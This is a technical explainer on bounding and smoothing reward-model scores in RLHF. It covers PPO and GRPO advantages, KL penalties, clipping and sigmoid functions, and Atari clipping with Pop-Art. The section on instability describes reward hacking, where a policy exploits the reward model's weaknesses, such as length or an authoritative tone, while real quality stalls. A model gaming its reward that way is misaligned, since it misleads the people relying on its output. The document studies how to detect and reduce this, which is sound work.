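# Bounded and smoothed reward functions for stabilising RLHF policy updates

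## How a reward score becomes a change to the model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model to people's preferences. Annotators compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a numerical score, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the language model so that its answers score higher. The score has no upper or lower limit, and a few extreme values can disturb training. Many training teams therefore transform the score before using it, with functions that cap it, flatten its extremes or average it. Judging whether that helps requires knowing how a score affects the model's parameters.

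Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) divides the basic RLHF method into three steps: train a model to follow instructions, collect preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the first model to score higher on the reward model. Developers now combine RLHF with reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers, and much of the evidence about unstable training comes from work on those tasks.

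### One prompt through the loop

Suppose the prompt asks why the sky is blue. The policy, the language model being trained, generates a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position it assigns a probability to every possible token, and the software samples one. The reward model then takes the prompt and the finished response and outputs a single number, such as 3.2, called the raw reward. If the trainer transforms that number, the result is called the shaped reward. Otherwise, the algorithm uses the raw reward.

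Next the algorithm compares the reward with the expected reward for the prompt. If responses to this prompt earn 2.0 on average, this one earned 1.2 more, and that difference is its advantage. The algorithm then adjusts the parameters to make the response's tokens more probable if the advantage is positive, or less probable if it is negative. The trainer does this for a batch of prompts at once, then samples new responses from the updated policy and repeats the process. A frozen copy of the policy from before RLHF, called the reference model, stays in memory throughout for comparison.

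### Why the score has no natural size

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the 1950s for paired comparisons:

P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(a) and r(b) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Equal scores give a 50% probability that an annotator prefers a to b. That probability is 73% if r(a) is higher by 1, 88% if it is higher by 2 and 99.3% if it is higher by 5. Training the reward model minimises −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), averaged over the annotators' comparisons.

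The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding 100 to both leaves every predicted preference unchanged. The constant can even differ between prompts, because the likelihood depends only on differences within a prompt, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out in its proof. A poem and a piece of code that both get a raw reward of 3 therefore need not be equally good. For this reason, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in a statistical survey also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, advise either fixing the scale by some normalisation or reading the scores only as relative rankings.

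The formula also sets no limit on the gap between two scores. The reward model is usually a language model with a linear layer on top, and a linear layer can output any real number. During training, the gradient from each pair pushes its two scores apart in proportion to 1 − sigmoid(gap), a weight that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes as a form of automatic attention to hard examples. The weight shrinks as the gap grows but never reaches zero, so for a pair with a single label, the loss is always a little lower at a wider gap. The best gap is finite only when labels conflict. If three in four annotators prefer a, for example, the best gap is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1. Lambert notes that most reward models have no regularisation beyond this loss.

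The push also becomes very weak as the gap grows. The weight is 0.12 at a gap of 2, 0.007 at 5, and 0.00005 at 10. Gaps of 5 and 10 give almost the same prediction about which response annotators will prefer (99.3% against 99.995%), so the preference data do little to determine which gap the reward model produces. But the reinforcement learning step rewards a lead of 10 twice as much as a lead of 5.

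The problem grows as training proceeds, because the policy starts to produce responses unlike any that annotators compared. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023) reports this problem in runs with a 7-billion-parameter model, where the rewards drifted from their original distribution and developed a long tail.

### From the score to the parameters

The algorithms in common use are policy-gradient methods. For each sampled token they change the parameters θ in proportion to

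A × ∇ log π(token | prompt and earlier tokens)

where π is the policy's probability for the token and A is the advantage. The gradient ∇ log π is the direction in parameter space that makes the token more probable. The advantage decides whether the step goes along that direction or against it, and how far. With everything else equal, ten times the advantage gives ten times the contribution to the update.

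Lambert gives the standard explanation that subtracting a baseline, such as the expected reward, can greatly reduce the variance of the gradient estimate compared with multiplying by the reward itself. The average gradient stays the same if the baseline b does not depend on the sampled token, because b × ∇ log π then averages to zero over the policy's own samples. A good baseline therefore removes the arbitrary offset of Bradley–Terry scores, but not their arbitrary scale.

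**The critic.** In PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), the algorithm behind much early RLHF, the baseline comes from a critic: a further network, usually as large as the policy, which predicts at every token the reward still to come. The simplest form of the advantage is

A = G − V

with G the return (the sum of rewards from that token to the end) and V the critic's prediction. Most implementations use generalised advantage estimation, which adds up one-step prediction errors with weights that decay along the response. That gives a less noisy estimate at the price of more dependence on the critic. The critic itself learns by minimising the squared error (V − G)², so one extreme return weighs on it out of proportion.

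**Ratio clipping.** Generating responses is expensive, so trainers like to take several gradient steps on one batch. After the first step the policy is no longer the one that wrote the responses. PPO keeps track of the drift through the ratio ρ between the token's current probability and its probability when the batch was sampled, and maximises

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

With ε = 0.2, the objective becomes flat and the gradient zero once a token with a positive advantage has become 20% more probable, or a token with a negative advantage 20% less probable. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) tested clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks with three random seeds each, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. The average score was 0.82 with ε = 0.2 and −0.39 with neither clipping nor a penalty. The second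 average was below zero because of a very poor result on one task.

PPO's clip does not limit the reward. The ratio of a token's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one starts at 1 for every new batch. Schulman and colleagues note that the clipped and unclipped objectives agree to first order at that point. The first step therefore uses the whole advantage, whether it is 1 or 50. Lambert describes one to four steps per batch as common practice, and with only one step the clip never acts. The clip also has no effect on a token whose advantage is negative and whose probability has risen, so a large negative advantage is not limited in that case.

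**Group normalisation.** GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in its DeepSeekMath paper, does without the critic. The policy writes a group of responses to the same prompt, and the advantage of response i is

A(i) = (r(i) − group mean) / group standard deviation

Every token in the response gets this same value. Implementations usually add a small constant to the denominator, which, as *OR Else* (2026) explains, prevents division by zero when all the scores are equal. For example, scores of 1, 2, 3 and 10 have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of about 3.5, so the advantages are −0.85, −0.57, −0.28 and 1.70. Multiplying all four scores by ten leaves the advantages unchanged. GRPO therefore removes both the offset and the arbitrary scale of the scores for each prompt, so bounding the reward is a different problem in GRPO than in PPO. However,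 scores of 2.01, 2.02, 2.03 and 2.10 produce practically the same four advantages, even though the responses may be equally good.

**The KL penalty.** Ratio clipping restrains each round of updates, but many small rounds can still carry the policy a long way. RLHF therefore usually maximises

reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference model)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from the reference model's. The trainer estimates it from the sampled tokens as the difference between the two models' log-probabilities. PPO implementations normally subtract this estimate from the reward at each token as a penalty and add the response's own reward at the last token, while GRPO puts the penalty directly into the loss. According to Liu and colleagues, the penalty is used because a policy that drifts too far may exploit weaknesses of the reward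 model instead of improving.

The coefficient β has meaning only relative to the size of the rewards. If every reward is multiplied by ten and β stays the same, the penalty becomes a tenth as strong relative to the rewards. This may partly explain why reports disagree about the penalty's effect. Zheng and colleagues found the penalty critical for long stable runs at a coefficient of 0.05. They contrast this with earlier work at the AI company Anthropic, which used 0.001 and saw no significant effect. The first coefficient is fifty times the second, and the reward models they apply to have no common scale.

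### Three failures that share one name

Engineers use "instability" for at least three different troubles, and a cure for one may do nothing for the others.

The first is noise in the updates. A few extreme advantages dominate a batch, and successive steps move the model in different directions. The critic has to fit widely varying returns and may diverge, meaning that its predictions get worse with training. The usual check is the critic loss. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, compare critic-loss curves for raw and bounded rewards and attribute the steadier curve to the bound. A lower loss alone is weak evidence of steadier training, because dividing every reward by ten cuts the squared error by a factor of a hundred even if the critic predicts no better. The evidence is good if the curve lacks the other's spikes, or if the loss stays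 lower after division by the variance of the returns. GRPO has no critic, so one monitors the size of the gradient instead.

The second is reward hacking, in which the raw reward keeps rising while the quality it should measure stalls or falls. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, trace it to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. In their account, a high score goes with real quality early in training, but strong optimisation moves the policy into regions that the reward model's training data hardly covered, where superficial features such as length or an authoritative tone dominate the score. Training can look stable while this happens. In the standard PPO run of Zheng and colleagues, the training losses converged smoothly and the reward rose, but neither human judges nor GPT-4 found correspondingly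 better answers. Program-checked rewards can be hacked too. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a field guide to failed training runs, mentions a reward that climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

Detecting reward hacking requires plotting the raw reward alongside a judged win rate, which is the share of prompts on which an outside judge prefers the policy's response to that of a fixed earlier model. The reward must be raw because a shaped reward with a ceiling flattens out by construction, which would hide a divergence between the two curves. The judge must be independent because, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns, scoring a policy with its own training reward model evaluates it with "the proxy it was trained to exploit". Judges also tend to favour long answers, so some evaluations report a length-controlled win rate.

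Collapse, the third failure, is an abrupt loss of both reward and quality from which the run does not recover. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026), a study of models trained to reason more briefly, defines it for its purposes as accuracy at least 5% below its peak for 200 or more consecutive steps, while average reasoning length falls below a set threshold (500 tokens on one mathematics test). Usage varies. Zheng and colleagues use "pattern collapse" for a policy that settles into fixed, high-scoring patterns, which is reward hacking by the definitions used here.

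Changes in KL divergence and response length can be signs of both. In the PPO runs of Zheng and colleagues, KL and length changed markedly when reward and judged quality diverged, and the failed policy wrote uniformly longer responses. In *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, responses became shorter. A sudden change in length in either direction is a reason to read samples. A sharp rise in KL means the policy has moved far from the reference model, but doesn't show whether the change is bad. Not every collapse begins with the reward. *Probing RLVR training instability through the lens of objective-level hacking* (2026) finds that, in training on checkable tasks, the earliest sign is often a growing mismatch between the token probabilities computed by the software that generates responses and those computed by the software that trains on them. Bounding the reward does not remove this mismatch.

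### Stable training and good models

Bounding the reward can affect the stability of training and the quality of the resulting model differently. Zheng and colleagues say that their own work aimed at stability more than final performance, and that stability does not guarantee performance. For example, a reward that hardly varied would make training very stable but teach the policy almost nothing.

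The measured advantage of a method depends on which checkpoints, or saved copies of the model, are compared. Suppose two runs both peak at a win rate of 65% at step 300, but by step 1,000 the first has fallen to 10% while the second is still at 65%. The second method leads by 55 points at the last checkpoint but has no lead in peak quality. Both results are correct, because the second method was more stable, but a team that evaluates its checkpoints and keeps the best one would get an equally good model from either. Stability is still useful in this case. Fu and colleagues argue that a longer stretch of high win rates makes the exact stopping point matter less and reduces the number of evaluations needed. But results from the last checkpoint alone don't show whether a method produces a better model or only a more stable run.

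Peak scores are biased upward, because the best of several noisy measurements is partly luck. Lambert cites a standard deviation of 1.24 points between repeated evaluations on AlpacaEval 3, an automatic test of chat quality. If ten checkpoints were equally good and the noise was independent and roughly normal, the highest score would be about 1.9 points above their true level on average. Choosing the checkpoint on one set of prompts and scoring it on another avoids most of this bias. One also cannot simply use the same step for every run. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on a family of reasoning models, gives results for one 7-billion-parameter model from steps 350, 550 and 950, depending on which stabilising measures the developers used.

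## Functions used to bound and rescale rewards

The slope of a shaping function determines how much it shrinks or enlarges small differences in raw reward. Where the slope is 0.25, a raw difference of 0.1 becomes a shaped difference of about 0.025, and where the slope is zero, the difference disappears. Responses in a flat region therefore receive the same shaped reward, which gives no basis for preferring one to another. The flat region doesn't block the gradient as a saturated unit inside a neural network would, because policy-gradient methods never differentiate the reward.

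In the formulas below, r is the raw reward, r_ref is the reference reward for the same prompt, and μ and s are a running mean and standard deviation of raw rewards from recent training. The function clip(r, a, b) returns a if r is below a, b if r is above b, and r otherwise.

### Ceilings and clips

The simplest function is a fixed ceiling:

min(r, c)

Rewards up to c pass unchanged, and anything higher earns c. Fu and colleagues used c = 5 in one of their PPO runs. A ceiling bounds the reward above only, so a response that scores −50 still enters the update at −50. Reward clipping adds a floor:

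clip(r, a, b)

*Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (2020), a study of unadvertised details in PPO code, reports that the code usually clips rewards to [−5, 5] or [−10, 10]. It normally divides rewards by a standard deviation first, so these wide limits affect only rare, extreme values.

The limits can also follow the data. Fu and colleagues tested

clip(r, μ − s, μ + s)

which is a much tighter restriction. If raw rewards follow a normal distribution, about 32% of them lie outside these limits, so the clip changes ordinary rewards as well as outliers.

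### Rescaling by running statistics

Reward scaling divides by a standard deviation and leaves the mean alone:

r / s

In the PPO code that *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* examines, s is the standard deviation of a rolling discounted sum of rewards. There is a good reason to leave the mean in place when a task pays a reward at every step: subtracting a constant from each step would change how much an agent gains by prolonging the episode. RLHF usually has one reward-model score per response, and the baseline removes a constant anyway. Trainers can therefore standardise fully:

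(r − μ) / s

Zheng and colleagues combine this with a clip:

clip((r − μ) / s, −δ, δ)

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I: PPO* recommends a recipe called PPO-max, which normalises each reward using the mean and variance of past rewards, then clips the result to between −δ and δ. One of the settings tested in the paper was δ = 0.3. If rewards were normally distributed, 76% of them would lie more than 0.3 standard deviations from the mean and be clipped to exactly −0.3 or 0.3.

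Standardising a reward without clipping it still limits its size if the mean and standard deviation include that reward, but the limit depends on the reward's weight in those statistics. Among n equally weighted values, none can lie more than √(n − 1) standard deviations from their mean. In *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) proved the equivalent limit for running averages. If the newest value has weight β in the averages, its standardised size cannot exceed √((1 − β)/β), whatever the distribution. For β = 0.0001, that limit is about 100, which is too high to give much protection on its own.

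Running min–max scaling uses the lowest and highest rewards seen so far:

(r − r_min) / (r_max − r_min)

The rescaled reward always lies between 0 and 1, provided that the trainer updates the running minimum and maximum before rescaling. However, the range between them never shrinks, so a single outlying score of 200 would compress all later rewards into a small part of the interval.

### Sigmoid, tanh and log-sigmoid

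Fu and colleagues recommend a function that they call Preference as Reward:

sigmoid(r − r_ref)

This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, so a shaped reward of 0.95 means the reward model gives the new response a 95% chance of beating the reference response. The slope is sigmoid × (1 − sigmoid), which is 0.25 at a centred reward of 0, 0.045 at 3 and 0.007 at 5. Fu and colleagues want the slope to be steepest at zero because the policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so its first centred rewards cluster there. They also consider low rewards safer to optimise than high ones. For comparison, they built a deliberately bad variant, sigmoid(3(z − 3)), where z is the centred reward. Its slope at zero is 0.0004, nearly 700 times smaller than the ordinary sigmoid's.

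When there are several reference responses, Fu and colleagues take the sigmoid of the response's score minus each reference's score, then average the results. Averaging makes the curve gentler if the references' scores differ. A response that scores 3 gets a reward of 0.95 against a single reference at 0, but only 0.75 against two references at −3 and 3. Fu and colleagues use ten references per prompt by default, though using one produced similar training curves.

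The hyperbolic tangent is a shifted and rescaled sigmoid, since tanh(z) = 2 × sigmoid(2z) − 1. It ranges from −1 to 1, has a slope of 1 at zero and flattens sooner than the sigmoid. Trainers can apply either function to the centred reward or directly to r.

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, take the logarithm as well:

log sigmoid(r − r_ref)

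The log-sigmoid can be derived by defining a good response as one that beats the reference. It has an upper bound of 0 and no lower bound. Its slope is close to 1 far below the reference, 0.5 at the reference, and soon approaches 0 above it. It therefore differs from the plain sigmoid mainly for poor responses. Improving a response from −4 to −3 earns 0.97 under the log-sigmoid and 0.03 under the sigmoid, while improving one from 3 to 4 earns 0.03 under both. So the log-sigmoid still rewards improvements to very poor responses, but it barely reduces extreme negative scores before they reach the critic.

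Wang and colleagues treated the reference as a hyperparameter. For helpfulness, they sampled 64 responses per prompt from the model before RLHF and used the estimated 85th percentile of their rewards, so that most early responses fall on the steep side of the function. For harmlessness, they used variations of "I can't answer that" as the reference.

### Ranks within a group

Ranking discards the size of the scores altogether. The trainer sorts the N responses to one prompt and gives the response of rank k, counted from the bottom, the value

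Φ⁻¹((k − 0.5) / N)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a percentile into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve. *Distributional Reward Calibration and Budget-Neutral Credit Assignment for Multimodal RLVR* (2026) uses this map in group-based training. Responses with equal scores share the average of their values, and a group without any variation gets an advantage of zero. The number of responses sets the limits, ±1.28 for five and ±1.86 for sixteen.

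A rank transform treats a narrow win and a wide one the same. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026), which includes a rank transform among its baselines, raises this objection. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026) uses a milder function, which takes each response's distance from a robust group centre and is nearly linear for small distances but levels off for large ones.

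None of these functions reverses the order of two responses to the same prompt when the statistics and references are the same for both, but some create ties.

| Function | Limits | Order within a prompt | Steepest | Needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(r, c) | Top only | Ties above c | Constant slope below c | A chosen c |
| clip(r, a, b) | Both | Ties outside the interval | Constant slope inside | Chosen a and b |
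| clip(r, μ − s, μ + s) | Both, but they move | Ties outside the interval | Constant slope inside | Running mean and deviation |
| r / s | None | Kept | Same slope everywhere | Running deviation |
| (r − μ) / s | None fixed | Kept | Same slope everywhere | Running mean and deviation |
| clip((r − μ) / s, −δ, δ) | Both | Ties outside the interval | Constant slope within δ deviations of the mean | Running mean and deviation, chosen δ |
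| Running min–max | Both | Kept | Same slope everywhere | Running minimum and maximum |
| sigmoid(r), tanh(r) | Both | Kept | At a raw reward of 0 | Nothing |
| sigmoid(r − r_ref), tanh(r − r_ref) | Both | Kept | At the reference reward | A reference response |
| log sigmoid(r − r_ref) | Top only | Kept | Far below the reference reward | A reference response |
| Rank within a group | Both | Kept | No slope: jumps when one response overtakes another | Several responses per prompt |

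### Five rewards through every function

Suppose five responses to one prompt have raw rewards of −4, 0, 1, 3 and 20, and the reference reward is 0. The running statistics are their mean, 4, and their standard deviation, 8.32. The functions use different units, so the last two columns give the steps from 1 to 3 and from 3 to 20 as shares of the whole range.

| Function | −4 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 20 | Step 1 to 3 | Step 3 to 20 |
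|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw reward | −4 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 20 | 8% | 71% |
| min(r, 5) | −4 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 22% | 22% |
| clip(r, −1, 1) | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| clip(r, μ − s, μ + s) | −4 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 12.32 | 12% | 57% |
| r / s | −0.48 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.36 | 2.40 | 8% | 71% |
| (r − μ) / s | −0.96 | −0.48 | −0.36 | −0.12 | 1.92 | 8% | 71% |
| Standardise, clip to ±0.3 | −0.30 | −0.30 | −0.30 | −0.12 | 0.30 | 30% | 70% |
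| Min–max | 0 | 0.167 | 0.208 | 0.292 | 1 | 8% | 71% |
| sigmoid | 0.018 | 0.500 | 0.731 | 0.953 | 1.000 | 23% | 5% |
| tanh | −0.999 | 0 | 0.762 | 0.995 | 1.000 | 12% | 0.2% |
| log sigmoid | −4.018 | −0.693 | −0.313 | −0.049 | 0.000 | 7% | 1% |
| Rank | −1.28 | −0.52 | 0 | 0.52 | 1.28 | 20% | 30% |

Scaling, standardising and min–max are linear functions with fixed statistics, so they change only the units and leave the outlier's share at 71%. Min–max is bounded, but the outlier still takes up most of its range. A bound alone keeps the critic's prediction targets from becoming large, but it does not make training robust to one extreme score.

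Standardising also lets an outlier shrink the differences between the other rewards. If the outlier were 2,000 instead of 20, its standardised value would rise only from 1.92 to 2.00, the maximum for five values, but the gap between the standardised values of 1 and 3 would shrink from 0.24 to 0.0025. *REATS* (2026), a system that trains a language model to combine time-series forecasts, uses bounded rewards partly to avoid this. One bad generation with an unbounded error inflates the group's standard deviation and leaves the good ones with almost identical advantages.

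The clipped versions depend heavily on which rewards were used to compute μ and s. Here the outlier has pulled the mean up to 4, so the clip at ±0.3 gives the three lowest responses the same value and keeps the response at 20 well above the one at 3. If earlier batches had instead fixed the mean at 0 and the deviation at 2, the same clip would return −0.3, 0, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3, giving the responses at 1, 3 and 20 the same value.

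The ceiling, the sigmoid and ranking all make the gap between 1 and 3 a larger share of the range. The sigmoid puts the outlier barely above the response that scored 3, while ranking puts it one full rank above, just as it would if the outlier had scored 3.01. With the log-sigmoid, most of the range separates the poor response at −4 from the others.

Changing the reward's units still affects PPO training because it changes the relative strength of the KL penalty. Comparing two shaping functions at the same KL coefficient β is therefore partly a comparison of two penalty strengths. Fu and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues both add the penalty after shaping, so even when the shaped reward is bounded, the total reward can fall outside those bounds.

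### Why centring matters

Wang and colleagues point out that Bradley–Terry training determines each prompt's scores only up to an arbitrary constant, so any nonlinear function of the raw reward is sensitive to that constant.

If one prompt's two responses score 0 and 1 and another's score 8 and 9, the reward model predicts the same preference for both prompts, 73% for the better response. The uncentred sigmoid turns the first pair into 0.500 and 0.731, a lead of 0.231, and the second into 0.9997 and 0.9999, a lead of 0.0002. The policy would learn about a thousand times less from the second prompt, even though the predicted preference is equally strong. If the reference responses score 0 and 8, centring gives both prompts the same shaped rewards.

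Ceilings and clips are nonlinear too. With min(r, 5), the responses at 8 and 9 tie, so the second prompt gives the policy no learning signal. Subtracting a running mean does not remove each prompt's constant, because the mean covers all prompts and the constant differs between them. Only a comparison within the same prompt removes it, using either a reference response or a group of the policy's own responses. Reference responses require extra sampling and scoring, but the reference model never changes, so a team can produce them once before training starts.

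### Hard and gradual limits

A hard clip has a slope of 1 inside its interval and 0 outside. It leaves rewards inside the interval unchanged, which is an advantage if their sizes are meaningful, but the incentive to improve stops abruptly at a threshold that someone has to choose. With a ceiling of 5, increasing the raw reward from 4 to 5 raises the clipped reward by 1, while increasing it from 5 to 6 has no effect. A sigmoid levels off gradually, but it changes every reward, including moderate ones, and weakens the incentive at the bottom of the range as much as at the top.

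A function that approaches its limit gradually preserves the order of all responses in principle, but the sigmoid flattens so fast that differences between high rewards soon become negligible. In 32-bit arithmetic, it rounds to exactly 1 for centred rewards above about 17, so responses with rewards of 20 and 40 tie, just as they would under a clip.

Some smooth functions approach their bounds more slowly than others. *REATS* compares three bounded functions for turning an error δ into a reward: max(0, 1 − kδ), exp(−kδ) and 1/(1 + kδ). With k = 1, errors of 10 and 20 both earn 0 under the first function and less than 0.0001 under the second. Under the third, they earn 0.091 and 0.048, so halving a large error still raises the reward noticeably. *REATS* adopts the third function for this reason. The sigmoid approaches its bounds exponentially, like the second function.

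### Fixed and moving limits

Suppose training raises the mean raw reward μ from 0 to 10 while the standard deviation s stays at 2. The interval of clip(r, μ − s, μ + s) then moves from [−2, 2] to [8, 12], so rewards are bounded within each batch but can rise without limit over the whole run. Standardised rewards behave similarly, because a response gets a positive reward for scoring above the recent average, however high that average has become. Neither function removes the incentive to push the raw reward into the region where the reward model is unreliable.

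With a fixed reference, the centred sigmoid has a slope of only 0.00005 at 10, so further increases in the raw reward barely change its output. A fixed ceiling at 5 would have cut off increases even earlier. Fixed limits are meant to do this, but if the limit is too low, learning stops while the responses could still improve. GRPO partly undoes this saturation because dividing by the group's standard deviation enlarges any small differences that remain.

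Standardising rewards with running statistics also changes the critic's targets during training. When the running mean rises from 0 to 10, the standardised reward of an unchanged response falls, so the critic's previously correct predictions become wrong.

### Reward clipping in Atari games

Researchers faced the same choice between fixed limits and adaptive scales when training networks to play video games. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) used the same network design and training settings for seven Atari games whose scores differ widely in size. During training, they replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1, and left zeros unchanged. For whole-number scores, this is the same as clipping to [−1, 1]. This change kept the error gradients on a comparable scale, so one learning rate could work for several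 games, but they acknowledged that the agent could no longer distinguish large rewards from small ones.

In Ms. Pac-Man, a ghost can be worth 1,600 points, yet after clipping it counts for no more than a pellet. As van Hasselt and colleagues put it, the agent then optimises the frequency of rewards instead of their sum. Their alternative, Pop-Art, keeps the true rewards and standardises the targets that the value network learns to predict (in PPO, the critic plays this part). Whenever the running mean and deviation change, Pop-Art also corrects the network's last layer:

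new weights = (σ / σ_new) × old weights

new bias = (σ × old bias + μ − μ_new) / σ_new

Here μ and σ are the running mean and deviation of the targets. If they move from 0 and 1 to 5 and 10, an internal output of 20 becomes 1.5, and converting back gives 10 × 1.5 + 5 = 20, so a correct prediction stays correct when μ and σ change. In a small regression test, van Hasselt and colleagues trained networks on numbers up to 1,023 and inserted the target 65,535 once every 1,000 samples. With rescaling alone, errors on ordinary numbers jumped after each large target because the new scale had altered all the other predictions, but Pop-Art largely avoided these jumps.

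Pop-Art did at least as well as clipping on 32 of 57 Atari games. The median difference in score was +0.4% and the mean was +34%, so a few large gains account for most of the average. With Pop-Art, the Ms. Pac-Man agent learned to hunt ghosts. In Time Pilot, the Pop-Art agent went for a valuable mothership and scored less than the agent trained with clipped rewards, which shot at everything that moved. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) attributes the good results of clipping to the coincidence that collecting many rewards of any size is a sound strategy in many Atari games.

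The advantage of adaptive scaling was clearer when one agent had to play all 57 games. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) reports that an agent with Pop-Art reached a median score of 110% of human performance with clipped rewards and 101% with unclipped ones. Without Pop-Art, the same agent barely reached 60% with clipping and stayed near 0% without it. According to *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021), most later Atari agents instead compress the value targets with a nonlinear function, which shrinks large values without cutting them off.

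The Atari results apply only partly to RLHF. Clipping a game's score discards true information about which actions matter, because the score is the actual goal. Flattening the top of a reward model's scale loses less, because its scores are estimates and the preference data barely constrain the size of large score differences between responses. Pop-Art would stabilise the critic in PPO but leave the objective unchanged, so the policy would still have an incentive to pursue extreme scores.

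## Mathematical arguments about noisy updates

In actor–critic training, an extreme reward affects the policy both by giving its own response an extreme advantage and by distorting the critic, whose predictions are used to compute the advantages of other responses. A calculation for a single batch shows both effects and how much the usual safeguards reduce them.

### One return of 30 in a batch of 64

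Suppose a batch contains 64 responses and the critic predicts a return of V = 1 for each. Sixty-three of the actual returns G scatter around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the last is 30. If each response counts as a single action with advantage A = G − V, a typical advantage is 0.5 in size and the outlier's is 29. The policy gradient weights each response by its advantage, so the outlier gets 58 times the weight of a typical response.

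The critic's gradient grows with the same error. Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *EasyPPO*, derive it for a critic whose last layer is linear. The prediction is V = W · h, where h is the vector of features that the network computes from the text and W holds the layer's weights. The squared error ½(V − G)² then has the gradient

(V − G) × h

If the feature vectors have similar lengths, the outlier again contributes 58 times as much as an ordinary response. The squared errors of the 63 ordinary responses add up to about 16, while the outlier's is 841, or 98% of the total. The ordinary errors also have mixed signs, so they partly cancel.

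The step that follows raises the critic's predictions for the outlier's prompt and for any text with similar features. If the critic predicts the same value for all 64 responses, its loss is lowest when that value is their mean return, (63 + 30)/64 = 1.45. A response with a return of 1.3 then has an advantage of −0.15, so the policy update makes it less probable even though it is better than most.

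Errors in the critic's predictions can bias the policy or only add noise, depending on λ, the parameter of generalised advantage estimation that sets how quickly the weights on later prediction errors decay. At λ = 1 without discounting, the advantage is G − V, so the critic's prediction V is only a baseline and errors in it don't change the average gradient. When λ is below 1, the advantage also includes the critic's predictions for later tokens, and errors in those predictions do change the average gradient. In *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve. With a modified ratio clip, training was stable at λ = 1 but unstable at λ = 0.99.

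Fu and colleagues used λ = 0.95 and a discount factor γ of 0.999. With those settings, the final reward has a weight of about 0.005 in the advantage of a token 100 positions earlier, so a reward of 30 directly adds only 0.16. Nearly all the rest of that advantage comes from the critic's predictions. In a long response, an extreme reward therefore affects the last few dozen tokens directly, but it affects earlier tokens mostly through what the critic learned from it.

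### What the usual safeguards leave in place

**Ratio clipping** has no effect on the first step on a batch, when the ratio is 1. Replacing the clip with a smooth penalty doesn't change this. Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues (2026), in *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models*, maximise

ρA − |A| (ρ − 1)² / 2ε

The slope of this function at ρ = 1 is still A. According to the paper, its method and the clipped one both simply maximise the advantage when there is a single update per batch.

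**Value clipping**, the critic's counterpart, removes the incentive to move a prediction more than a set distance from its value at the start of the update. *T1* (2026), a report on training agents for long tasks with a 122-billion-parameter policy and an equally large critic, sets that distance at 0.2. In the example, the return of 30 stops raising the critic's prediction once it passes 1.2. But the first step still uses the full error of 29, because the prediction has not yet moved. The limit is also in the same units as the reward, so 0.2 is tight for returns near 30 and loose for returns between 0 and 1.

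**Gradient-norm clipping** shortens the whole batch's gradient g if its length exceeds a threshold c:

g × min(1, c / ‖g‖)

Clipping the parameter gradient multiplies every response's contribution by the same factor, so the update keeps its direction and the outlier still counts 58 times as much as an ordinary response. The shorter step also shrinks the contribution of the other 63 responses. *Optimized Gradient Clipping for Noisy Label Learning* (2024) cites a 2020 finding of the same weakness in supervised learning, where clipping the parameter gradient does not effectively counteract wrongly labelled examples.

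Splitting the batch into M mini-batches and clipping each one's gradient separately helps somewhat, because an outlier can then distort only its own mini-batch's gradient. Zhou and colleagues prove that replacing one response with an arbitrarily extreme one moves the average clipped gradient by at most 2c/M. That limit is 2c with one mini-batch, enough to reverse a gradient of the maximum length c, and falls to c/2 with four. However, smaller mini-batches average out less ordinary noise, and the proof holds the critic's parameters fixed, so it does not bound the change after several optimiser steps.

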